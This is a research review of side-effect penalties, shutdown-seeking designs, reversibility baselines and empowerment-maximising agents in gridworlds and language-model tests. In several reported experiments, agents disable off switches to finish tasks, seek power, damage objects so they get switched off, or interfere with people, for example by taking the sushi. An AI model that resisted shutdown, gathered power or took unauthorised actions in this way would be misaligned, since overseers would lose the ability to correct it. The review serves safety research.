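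Conitzer develops a version in which the AI works on a useful task only if it cannot shut itself down. The AI runs inside a weak enclosure. An off switch sits just outside, and a much stronger enclosure surrounds both. Any ability that would worry people, such as unrestricted access to the web, should also let the AI reach the switch.

An AI whose only goal is to be shut down has no reason to be careful with a vase. The only object it has a clear reason to protect is its shutdown switch, because it values only the options that help it reach the switch and has no use for any that would remain open after its shutdown.

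An AI that wants only to be shut down may have a reason to cause damage. Thornley and colleagues warn that it might misbehave so that people will switch it off, or do serious harm to make sure nobody can turn it back on. Suppose people switch a robot off 90 percent of the time when it works well and 99 percent of the time when it smashes a vase. A robot that wants only to be off will smash the vase. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome a related objection, that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down.

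Designers could make shutdown a dependable reward for good work, which would weaken an AI's motive to misbehave in order to be shut down. Conitzer also considers this arrangement. But Conitzer wants a powerful AI to shut down quickly, before it can change much in the world. If a weaker AI also wants to be shut down quickly, and good work takes all day, it may prefer to smash a vase in the first five minutes so that someone turns it off.

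An AI that wants to be off may still seek power, too. Conitzer notes that an AI that cannot yet shut itself down might gather power to do so, change the world to make its plan more reliable, or create other powerful AIs to check that it has succeeded. It might even destroy the world to shut itself down. Conitzer therefore wants shutdown to be graceful as well as quick, and sees methods that limit side effects and irreversible changes as a complement to the goal of shutdown. In this design, caution about the vase would have to come from those methods.

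## Side-effect experiments: penalising lost options and gained options

Making an agent indifferent to shutdown removes one motive for power-seeking, but its effect on caution is unclear. In side-effect experiments, researchers start with an agent that has no reason to be careful, deduct reward when it changes what it can do, and observe what damage it causes. In some of these experiments the agent can also disable an off switch, which tests whether designers can get caution without power-seeking.

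### What the penalties measure

In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. The simplest choice for d is *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current one. Unreachability fails to distinguish small losses from large ones. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back to the baseline and the penalty is at its maximum, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to spare a second vase.

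*Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over every state s in the set S of all states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a world of only two vases, which has four states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. With one broken, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the other vase leaves one reachable state and raises the penalty to 3/4.

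Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

reward = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅)].

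R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing expresses the change as a share of the agent's total ability, so that a given λ has roughly the same effect in different worlds.

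The two penalties differ in what they count as an option and in which changes they penalise. Relative reachability counts states and, because it uses a "max", penalises only losses. AUP counts goals and uses an absolute value, so it penalises gains and losses equally. Krakovna and colleagues point out that these choices are independent, so a designer could also count states and penalise any change, or count goals and penalise only losses.

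### A vase and an off switch under each penalty

Suppose the robot with the box has four auxiliary goals: the vase on its stand, broken pieces in the bin, the cupboard open, and the robot at the window. Its ability at each goal is 1 if it can still achieve it and 0 if it cannot. A robot that is switched off scores 0 on all four. For simplicity, the penalty here is the average change in ability, without the division.

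| Action | Average ability if it does nothing | Average ability if it acts | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Take the key before the caretaker does | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Disable the switch just before someone presses it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose finishing the task earns the robot a reward of 1, walking round the vase reduces the reward by 0.1, and each penalty is multiplied by 1.2. Under either penalty, breaking the vase saves 0.1 but loses 0.3, so the robot walks round it. Disabling the switch lets the robot finish the task and gain 1. If only lost options are penalised, disabling the switch incurs no penalty, so the robot disables it. If any change in options is penalised, the penalty is 1.2, which is more than the robot would gain, so it leaves the switch alone.

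The penalty's strength also matters. With a multiplier between 0.4 and 1, the two-sided penalty protects the vase but not the switch, because finishing the task is worth much more than avoiding a detour.

Turner and colleagues chose the two-sided form for this reason. People need to be able to correct an agent, and an agent that escapes shutdown has gained ability compared with one that accepts it, so the penalty discourages escape. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes the agent less willing to make improvements. If the vase were about to fall, catching it would raise the robot's average ability from 0.75 to 1, and the robot would receive a penalty of 0.3.

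### What the gridworld agents did

Turner and colleagues tested these choices on small grids where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. In one grid, an agent taking the direct route pushed a crate into a corner, where it stayed stuck permanently. In another, an agent taking the direct route ran into a person pacing back and forth. In a third, the agent would shut down after two steps, before it could reach the goal, unless it disabled an off switch. The best result in that grid was for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

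Most of the agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. Nobody told the agents that the crate, the person or the switch mattered.

| Agent | Jams the crate | Runs into the person | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | No | No | Yes |
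| AUP, looking one step ahead | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | No | No | No |
| Full AUP | No | No | No |

The row for AUP on losses only is the most informative, because that agent differs from full AUP only in not being penalised for gains. Both agents spared the crate and the person, but only full AUP accepted shutdown. Within these grids, this is strong evidence against the broadest form of the removal claim, because penalising gains curbed one kind of power-seeking without removing the caution.

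This result is weaker evidence about whether power-seeking and caution share a cause, because the agents' caution came from the penalty while their resistance to shutdown came from the task. The agent with no penalty disabled the switch and jammed the crate, so an ordinary goal gave it a reason to keep running but no reason to keep the crate movable. The agents penalised only for losing options also disabled the switch to complete the task, and their penalty neither encouraged nor discouraged this.

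Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch grid, measuring changes against a baseline world in which the agent never acts. Penalties on losses alone again led the agent to disable the switch, but penalties on any change did not. This held whether the penalties counted states or goals. With the unreachability penalty, the agent left the switch working but failed in a separate grid, where it pushed a box into a corner. Moving the box in either direction incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route.

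In their small worlds, the two studies produced every combination of caution and acceptance of shutdown, so an agent there can show either behaviour without the other. Agents with full AUP were cautious and accepted shutdown. Those with loss-only penalties were cautious but resisted shutdown, while those with the unreachability penalty accepted shutdown but were not cautious. The agent with no penalty was not cautious and resisted shutdown.

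But the result for the switch depends on details of the set-up. Krakovna and colleagues found that it did not hold in an older grid where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also found that an agent penalised using the starting state as the baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' version with the same baseline disabled it. The baseline matters even more for whether an agent interferes with other people's actions.

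### Why looking one step ahead was not enough

One of the AUP agents disabled the switch even though it was penalised for gaining options. Its penalty compared acting now with waiting for a single step. After waiting one step, the agent would still have time to disable the switch, so waiting hardly reduced its options and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately was small.

Turner and colleagues work this out for an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At the discount rate in their experiments, 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives that goal a value of 250. By their calculation, waiting one step gives it 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. If the comparison were with being off, the penalty would be 250. The full version of AUP therefore compares the predicted results of acting once and then doing nothing until the ninth step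 with those of doing nothing throughout. By the ninth step, the switch would have turned off an agent that did nothing, so the difference is large.

The penalty strength, λ, was 0.67. Reaching the goal square ends the episode and removes all the agent's abilities, so finishing is worth only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Disabling the switch first adds a further penalty of nearly 0.67, which gives the whole plan a negative value. But for the agent that looks one step ahead, disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, so the plan is still worth about 0.33. That agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that strength no agent reached the goal.

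This weakness matters outside gridworlds. A penalty with a short horizon would miss an agent gaining power in many small steps, each of which the agent could just as easily take a moment later, even though it would detect a broken vase immediately.

### When the agent has its own reason to keep options open

In these experiments the designers imposed the penalty. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, returned to the agent in Turner's thesis that acts before it learns its goal, and asked which penalty it would adopt for itself. In their model, a person reveals the goal with probability p at each step. One reward function that leads to the best behaviour is

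average reward − p/(1 − p) × [average ability in the baseline − average ability now],

where the averages run over the possible goals. This formula resembles AUP but has neither a "max" nor an absolute value. It deducts reward for a loss of ability and adds reward for a gain.

In the table above, such a robot would lose 0.25 by breaking the vase, gain 0.25 by taking the key and gain 1 by disabling the switch, each multiplied by the same weight. One motive produces both caution and power-seeking, as the common-cause claim predicts, but the incentive to disable the switch is four times as strong as either of the others. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that they could no longer reach it.

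The model leaves out the most important part of that danger, because the agent's actions cannot affect when the person reveals the goal. It does show why the sign of the penalty matters. An uncertain agent would not choose, for its own benefit, a two-sided penalty on both lost and gained options. Designers have to impose it, and doing so breaks the link between caution and power-seeking that would otherwise hold.

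Turner told AXRP that in a small grid with no computers to build and nobody to overpower, an agent that maximised its power would also go round the crate, because jamming it closes off options. He would not want to use that policy in the real world. A motive that is harmless in the grid becomes dangerous there because there is so much more to gain.

### Larger worlds with a single auxiliary goal

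The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around a large grid, creating and destroying cells. Green cells form fragile patterns unrelated to the agent's task, and the agent can disturb them just by walking past.

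Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score. They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, on the task alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells on marked squares | 28% | Higher |
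| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Random rewards for every state would have been far too hard to learn in a world this size. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it saw, and a neural network learned to compress each view into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

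Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty, which deducted reward for every cell that differed from the start. Agents trained with it caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks where nothing appeared at random, but earned less reward. In the task where yellow cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward because they wandered erratically. AUP did better there because it barely penalised changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate it could put back.

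The gain in reward was surprising because a penalty should only make the task harder. An agent that already played perfectly could not have improved, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards better play. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving altogether.

These results show that a penalty on changed abilities can produce caution in worlds too complex for anyone to list the hazards. They are much weaker evidence about power-seeking, because the games had no off switch and nobody who might correct the agent, and the study did not compare AUP with a version that ignored gains. The evidence that an agent can be cautious without resisting shutdown therefore still comes from the small grids.

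### Why random goals worked

Surprisingly, random goals can protect a crate, and five were enough in the simplest crate grid. Turner and colleagues had expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "do not cause side effects", if abilities at different goals were unrelated.

The room with forty arrangements shows why so few random goals are enough. The vase is whole in half of the arrangements, so a random goal has a one in two chance of ranking one of those highest. A very patient robot that breaks the vase becomes worse at any such goal. The chance that none of five random goals is of this kind is 1 in 32, and with 30 goals it is about one in a billion.

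A penalty based on purely random goals can register almost any large change and still give it very little weight. If the robot can reach any arrangement quickly, breaking the vase lowers its average ability by only about 2.4 percent. With λ at 0.67, that deducts 0.016 from a task worth 1. At a discount rate of 0.996, each extra step lowers the task's value by about 0.004, so the robot would take a short detour to avoid the vase but would break it to save five steps. In a room with 4,000 arrangements, half of them with a whole vase, the deduction would be less than 0.0002, and the robot would not take even one extra step to avoid breaking the vase.

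This puzzle led Turner to the work on power-seeking. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal explanation of why AUP worked, only the intuition that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A dead agent, for example, can achieve neither of two goals, and a faster one is probably better at both. Looking for an explanation in simple decision processes, Turner found that the same structure was relevant to why agents with different goals would all tend to seek power. The theorems about power-seeking thus began partly as an attempt to explain a method for producing caution. This gives the common-cause claim some support, though it concerns the structure of the world more than the motives of any particular agent.

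The Game of Life results don't fully fit the explanation that an agent's abilities all rise and fall together. If abilities did move together, adding auxiliary goals should do no harm, but four or eight goals worked worse than one. A goal that was just a random projection of the agent's view onto a single number, with no trained network, worked well in the task with yellow cells but barely reduced side effects in the other tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes the agent less able to achieve a wide range of goals, but they don't explain why using more auxiliary goals worked worse.

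### When the agent's abilities are the wrong thing to protect

The auxiliary goals must describe the world at roughly the level of detail people care about. A household robot whose auxiliary goals concerned the exact position of every dust particle might rate opening a window as worse than breaking a vase. On AXRP, Daniel Filan noted that people might care about a gas's temperature or pressure but not the position of every molecule. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should take the same form as the agent's actual task, which probably concerns objects and their features.

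An agent can also destroy things without penalty if losing them doesn't change its abilities as it measures them. In the Game of Life, the auxiliary goal depended only on a small window around the agent, and Turner and colleagues note that auxiliary goals may not reflect an agent's distant effects. A software agent whose auxiliary goals concerned only the folders it works in could delete a backup elsewhere without any penalty. Penalising changes in the robot's abilities also doesn't protect sentimental value. If the robot can print another vase of the same shape, it receives almost no penalty for breaking the original, even if the original belonged to the owner's grandmother.

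*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes AUP and a related method as protecting "the agent's own options" by adding a term to the reward. The paper's own design limits harm to the person and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. A robot built this way would spare the grandmother's vase if losing it counted as harm, even if the robot could print a replacement.

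AUP also depends on people being able to correct the agent, as Turner acknowledged. Otherwise the agent may keep every option open and still pursue the wrong goal, though more modestly. Two-sided AUP helps keep people in charge when the goals it uses to measure side effects reflect what the agent gains by avoiding shutdown. Turner did not think it would do much to prevent manipulation, except where manipulating people would give the agent more power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable.

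*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that it presents no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. Turner had come to doubt that there was a clean way to do so within the framework of maximising a reward. One idea was to penalise an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its *main* goal, since a powerful AI would do more harm by taking control than by breaking vases. Even if a penalty worked, Turner expected competing companies to weaken it to get more useful work out of their systems, and some to weaken it too much.

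### Tests since 2025

Recent work has mostly added little to the comparison between losses and gains. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers on language-model agents have mainly studied side effects when evaluating models, whereas earlier work built penalties into training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of runs. This figure measures whether the agent had permission for what it did, regardless of whether anyone could undo it.

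*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing, as AUP does, but is designed to penalise only negative effects. By the reasoning above, if such a penalty counts avoiding shutdown as a gain, it gives the agent no reason to leave its off switch alone. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep AUP's two-sided formula, which penalises gains as well as losses, but replace the agent's abilities with scores from overseers. Their method is therefore a way to supervise an agent rather than a test of what it does about its own options.

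The closest recent counterpart to the early experiments measures both behaviours but applies no penalty. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of a box-pushing grid and an off-switch grid without telling them the objective. They scored each model on a hidden measure of safe performance, with a maximum of about 45 for the box-pushing grid and 40 for the off-switch grid.

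| Model | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.5 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.8 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 34.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 22.8 | 41.3 |

GPT-5-mini had the best score with the box and a poor one with the switch, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the worst with the box and the best with the switch. This contrast may not be further evidence that the two behaviours are separate, because the Qwen model misread the switch task. Çağatan and Zhao read through its moves and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked straight into the square, shut down, and concluded that it had picked the item up. Its high score therefore doesn't show whether it would accept being shut down, and the other models' low scores may be due as much to confusion about the grid as to any resistance.

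## When preserving reversibility makes an agent interfere with others

An agent rewarded for keeping states reachable has a reason to stop a person from eating lunch or throwing away old letters, because the agent loses the same options no matter who makes the change. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would resist other agents' actions and even natural processes.

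### Sushi on a conveyor belt

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to test for this behaviour. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to interfere.

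An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 means taking the sushi. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured against the starting state, the score fell to 0, because the sushi was uneaten at the start and letting the person eat it counted as a loss of options.

An agent penalised only for being unable to return to the starting state did not take the sushi off the conveyor belt, because the belt kept moving and the agent could never restore that state whatever it did. Victoria Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast (2021) that this result was an artefact of the grid.

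*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a similar test in which a pallet moves towards a person. Of the seven agents tested, only the one that compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet. The same agent had avoided jamming the crate in another grid.

### Defining interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that damage matters because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, like the robot with the box that will get a new task tomorrow. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

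extra reward = β × D × Σ over tasks i of F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ].

Each task is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and β is the weight on future tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step.

They define interference by imagining an agent that has no current task and receives only the extra reward. A *baseline policy* is a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some other policy would earn it more total reward than the baseline. An agent without such an incentive does nothing unless someone gives it a task.

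They illustrate this with a world of two states, which we can think of as uneaten and eaten sushi. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi at the first step, but the agent can also keep it uneaten forever. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a future task is equally likely to need either state. If we leave out the first moment, which is the same in both cases, the agent earns 0.495β by doing nothing and 0.985β by keeping the sushi uneaten. Keeping it earns almost twice as much because the agent can still let the person eat it later, whereas nobody can restore it once it is eaten. The incentive to interfere would disappear only if the future task were at least 100 times as likely to need eaten sushi as uneaten sushi.

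To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same number of steps. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have completed it. In a deterministic world, the term for each task becomes γ^max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the real agent and the reference agent need. The reference agent has let the person eat the sushi, so the real agent no longer earns anything for tasks that need uneaten sushi. Doing nothing still earns 0.495β, but keeping the sushi now earns 0.490β.

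They prove that this removes the interference incentive in every deterministic environment. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no policy can earn more from a future task than the baseline policy does. In these environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The theorem does not cover an agent that would take the sushi to help with its current task. In the two-state world, keeping the sushi reduces the extra reward by only about 1 percent, so although the method removes one reason to interfere, it gives the agent little reason not to.

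### Results with and without a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on five grids. One was the sushi grid, and in two others the shortest path broke a vase in one and jammed a box in a corner in the other. In the last two, the agent had to collect two coins and three coins respectively, and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes got stuck. The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused damage. The approximate versions used a neural network to estimate how well the agent could do at future tasks.

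| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

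The exact method needed too much memory for the grid with three coins. The agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did badly in both coin grids because coins disappear when collected, which made the starting state unreachable. After that, the agent had no reason to spare the boxes.

These results support the common-cause claim more directly than the earlier side-effect experiments, in which caution came from a penalty and resistance to shutdown came from the task. Here, rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible stopped it from breaking the vase and jamming boxes, but also made it start taking the sushi. Taking the sushi is both cautious and controlling, because it prevents an irreversible loss by stopping a person from doing what they want. This control is very limited, though, and falls far short of resisting shutdown.

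Adding a baseline stopped the exact agent from taking the sushi without making it any less careful. This is evidence against the removal claim, but the test was easy. In the four grids that measured damage, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline had almost nothing to filter out. A harder test would put the vase and the sushi in the same room with a person who sometimes moves both.

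### Three possible baselines

Designers have mainly considered three baselines: the starting state, what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and what would happen if it did nothing from now on. The table shows how an agent penalised for making states harder to reach would behave under each. The sushi and vase columns match experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, and the door column follows from an example they published later.

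| Baseline | Takes the sushi | Puts a rescued vase back in danger | Closes a door it had to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never having acted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing from now on | No | No | No |

Comparing the world with its starting state works well if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise it penalises the agent for ordinary events, such as the movement of a clock's hands, as Turner and colleagues point out.

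Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted solves the sushi problem, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates a problem on another conveyor belt, where a vase will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this grid, while an agent with a discounted reachability penalty scored 0. Without discounting, a penalty only for lost options avoided the problem, because the agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it did not reduce the agent's options.

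Offsetting can also interfere with other people. On AXRP, Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do things they otherwise could not have done. Krakovna agreed that it would be hard to list all the good consequences the AI should leave alone. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that undoing an old change could cause severe harm if people have since made decisions that depend on it.

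The third baseline avoids offsetting by starting a new comparison at each step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent leaves it there. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. Once an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more. Designers can partly fix this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action, as full AUP did in the off-switch grid.

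Even with such predictions, the agent has no reason to prevent damage it has already been penalised for. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the shopping earns 1, breaking the vase subtracts 0.3 and closing the door subtracts 0.05. With the third baseline, the agent receives the 0.3 penalty as soon as it opens the door. It then ends up with 0.7 if it leaves the door open and 0.65 if it closes the door, so it leaves the door open. If the baseline is never having acted, closing the door avoids the 0.3 penalty and leaves the agent with 0.95.

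Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that under the third baseline, the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that a baseline in which the agent never acted is no safer if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

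Turner and colleagues introduced the third baseline in 2019. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a revised version of their 2018 paper, but by 2020 they recommended comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. They suggested that the task reward could prevent harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is whole instead of only for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to resist shutdown, because it keeps earning reward after finishing its task. They also point out that many tasks have no clear finished state. They suggest a causal model that lets the agent undo the effects of intermediate steps, such as opening a door, but not the consequences of achieving its goal.

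### When the outcome depends on chance

The theorem about interference does not extend to environments with random events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase.

The formula can fail if the real agent and the reference agent face separate random events. Suppose a future task needs the vase. If the real agent does nothing, its vase and the reference agent's vase each have a 90 percent chance of surviving, so there is an 81 percent chance that both do. If the real agent keeps the person out, its own vase is safe and the chance that both survive rises to 90 percent, so it again has a reason to interfere.

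Krakovna and colleagues would prefer the real agent and the reference agent to face the same random events. If the person was going to knock over the vase, the reference agent would lose it too, and the real agent would gain nothing by keeping the person out. A simulator can do this by reusing random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it in the real world.

### Choosing what should happen by default

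Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people's goals. Measuring against the starting state assumes that people have already arranged things as they want them. Measuring against what would have happened if the agent had never acted assumes that events already under way will turn out well. Measuring against what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on assumes that people will keep adapting to what it does.

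Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, because the agent did not cause it. But this treats a person eating sushi the same as a toddler swallowing a coin. Most people would want a household robot to allow the first and prevent the second. The robot cannot distinguish them by counting options, so the designer has to add a judgment about what people want. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of side effects probably has to include some human values to be useful.

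Designers also have to decide what "doing nothing" means outside a grid. Krakovna and colleagues assume someone supplies the baseline policy, and the method Overman and Bayati published in 2026 still starts from a given baseline action.

The choice of default can also make an agent's caution depend on whether it accepts shutdown. Suppose people will permanently switch the agent off if it does nothing. The reference agent then cannot complete any future task that requires it to be running, so the real agent earns no extra reward for keeping such tasks possible. If its current task gives it a reason to disable the switch, it can do so and then break every vase in the room without losing any of this reward. This follows from the formula, though Krakovna and colleagues did not test it.

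An agent that cares about others instead of its own options may still interfere with them. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) describes three agents that want to reach an exit. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and the second agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second agent's losses ten times the weight of its own, keeping the third agent out of the garden is worth 200 to it. It therefore builds a fence, even though it loses 50 by doing so, and the third agent has to take a longer path.

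## Experiments with agents that maximise their own empowerment

The agents that spared vases and took sushi were also doing a task. Other researchers have tested agents that have no task and try only to keep their own influence over the future high. Whatever these agents protect, build or destroy comes from that aim alone.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure these agents maximise, *empowerment*, in 2005. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register some steps later. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the agent sends a sequence of actions and receives the state that results. Salge and colleagues define it as

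empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, S′ is what the sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is any way of choosing the actions at random. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Empowerment is therefore high when many outcomes are possible and the agent's actions determine which one occurs.

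In a deterministic world the second term is zero, which leaves the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open it can reach five tiles in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6. Planning further ahead widens the gap:

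| Position in a large empty room | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 tiles (2.3 bits) | 13 tiles (3.7 bits) | 61 tiles (5.9 bits) |
| Against a wall | 4 tiles (2.0 bits) | 9 tiles (3.2 bits) | 36 tiles (5.2 bits) |
| In a corner | 3 tiles (1.6 bits) | 6 tiles (2.6 bits) | 21 tiles (4.4 bits) |

The agent does not have to use any of these options. In most of the experiments it takes the next step that leads to the state with the highest empowerment, so in this room it would walk away from the walls and then stay clear of them.

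### Staying alive

Counting outcomes becomes impractical because every movable object multiplies the number of states. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from images. One network generates five-step plans, and another uses where the agent started and finished to predict which plan it followed. The more often the prediction is right, the more clearly the agent's actions determine the outcome.

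In one of Mohamed and Rezende's mazes, lava spread from a source at the bottom until it filled the corridors. The agent saved itself by walling off the entrance to one corridor. In a simulated 3D world, the agent learned to escape a predator that chased it and sent it to a random place after each catch. The agent got no reward for avoiding the lava or the predator. It avoided them because being engulfed or caught would have reduced its influence.

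None of these worlds contained an off switch, but an agent maximising empowerment would almost certainly avoid being switched off, because that state has, by definition, the lowest possible empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that such an agent will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment, even if its owner wants it there.

### One motive in three bodies

The most useful evidence about caution comes from a world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani put an agent on top of five layers of earth, in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. It could pick up one block at a time, then put it down elsewhere or destroy it. It judged each possible move by sampling 1,000 random 15-step plans and counting the different places where they ended. The researchers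 varied the agent's body but kept its motive the same.

| Body | What the agent typically did in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Walks but cannot climb | Stayed where it was |
| Walks and can climb one block | Dug down and built staircases from the blocks |
| Flies | Dug down and destroyed the blocks |

Both agents measured their options by the number of places they could reach. The agent that could not climb was cautious because it could never have got out of a hole, so digging one would have left it fewer places to reach. The same measure made the flying agent destructive, since blocks were only obstacles to it. Nothing in this world creates new earth, so the destruction was permanent, but losing the earth did not reduce the number of places the agent could reach.

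This supports a narrow version of the common-cause claim. Keeping options open led one agent to avoid trapping itself and made another careless with its surroundings. The second agent might have spared the blocks if its sensors had registered them as well as its own position, because destroying one would then have reduced the number of arrangements it counted. The study suggests adding such sensors but does not test them.

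In an earlier experiment, which Salge and colleagues describe in their review, an agent's empowerment depended on what it could sense. An agent that could both push and see a box had more empowerment near the box. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference to its empowerment. A robot that maximises its empowerment therefore gains nothing by sparing a vase it cannot perceive.

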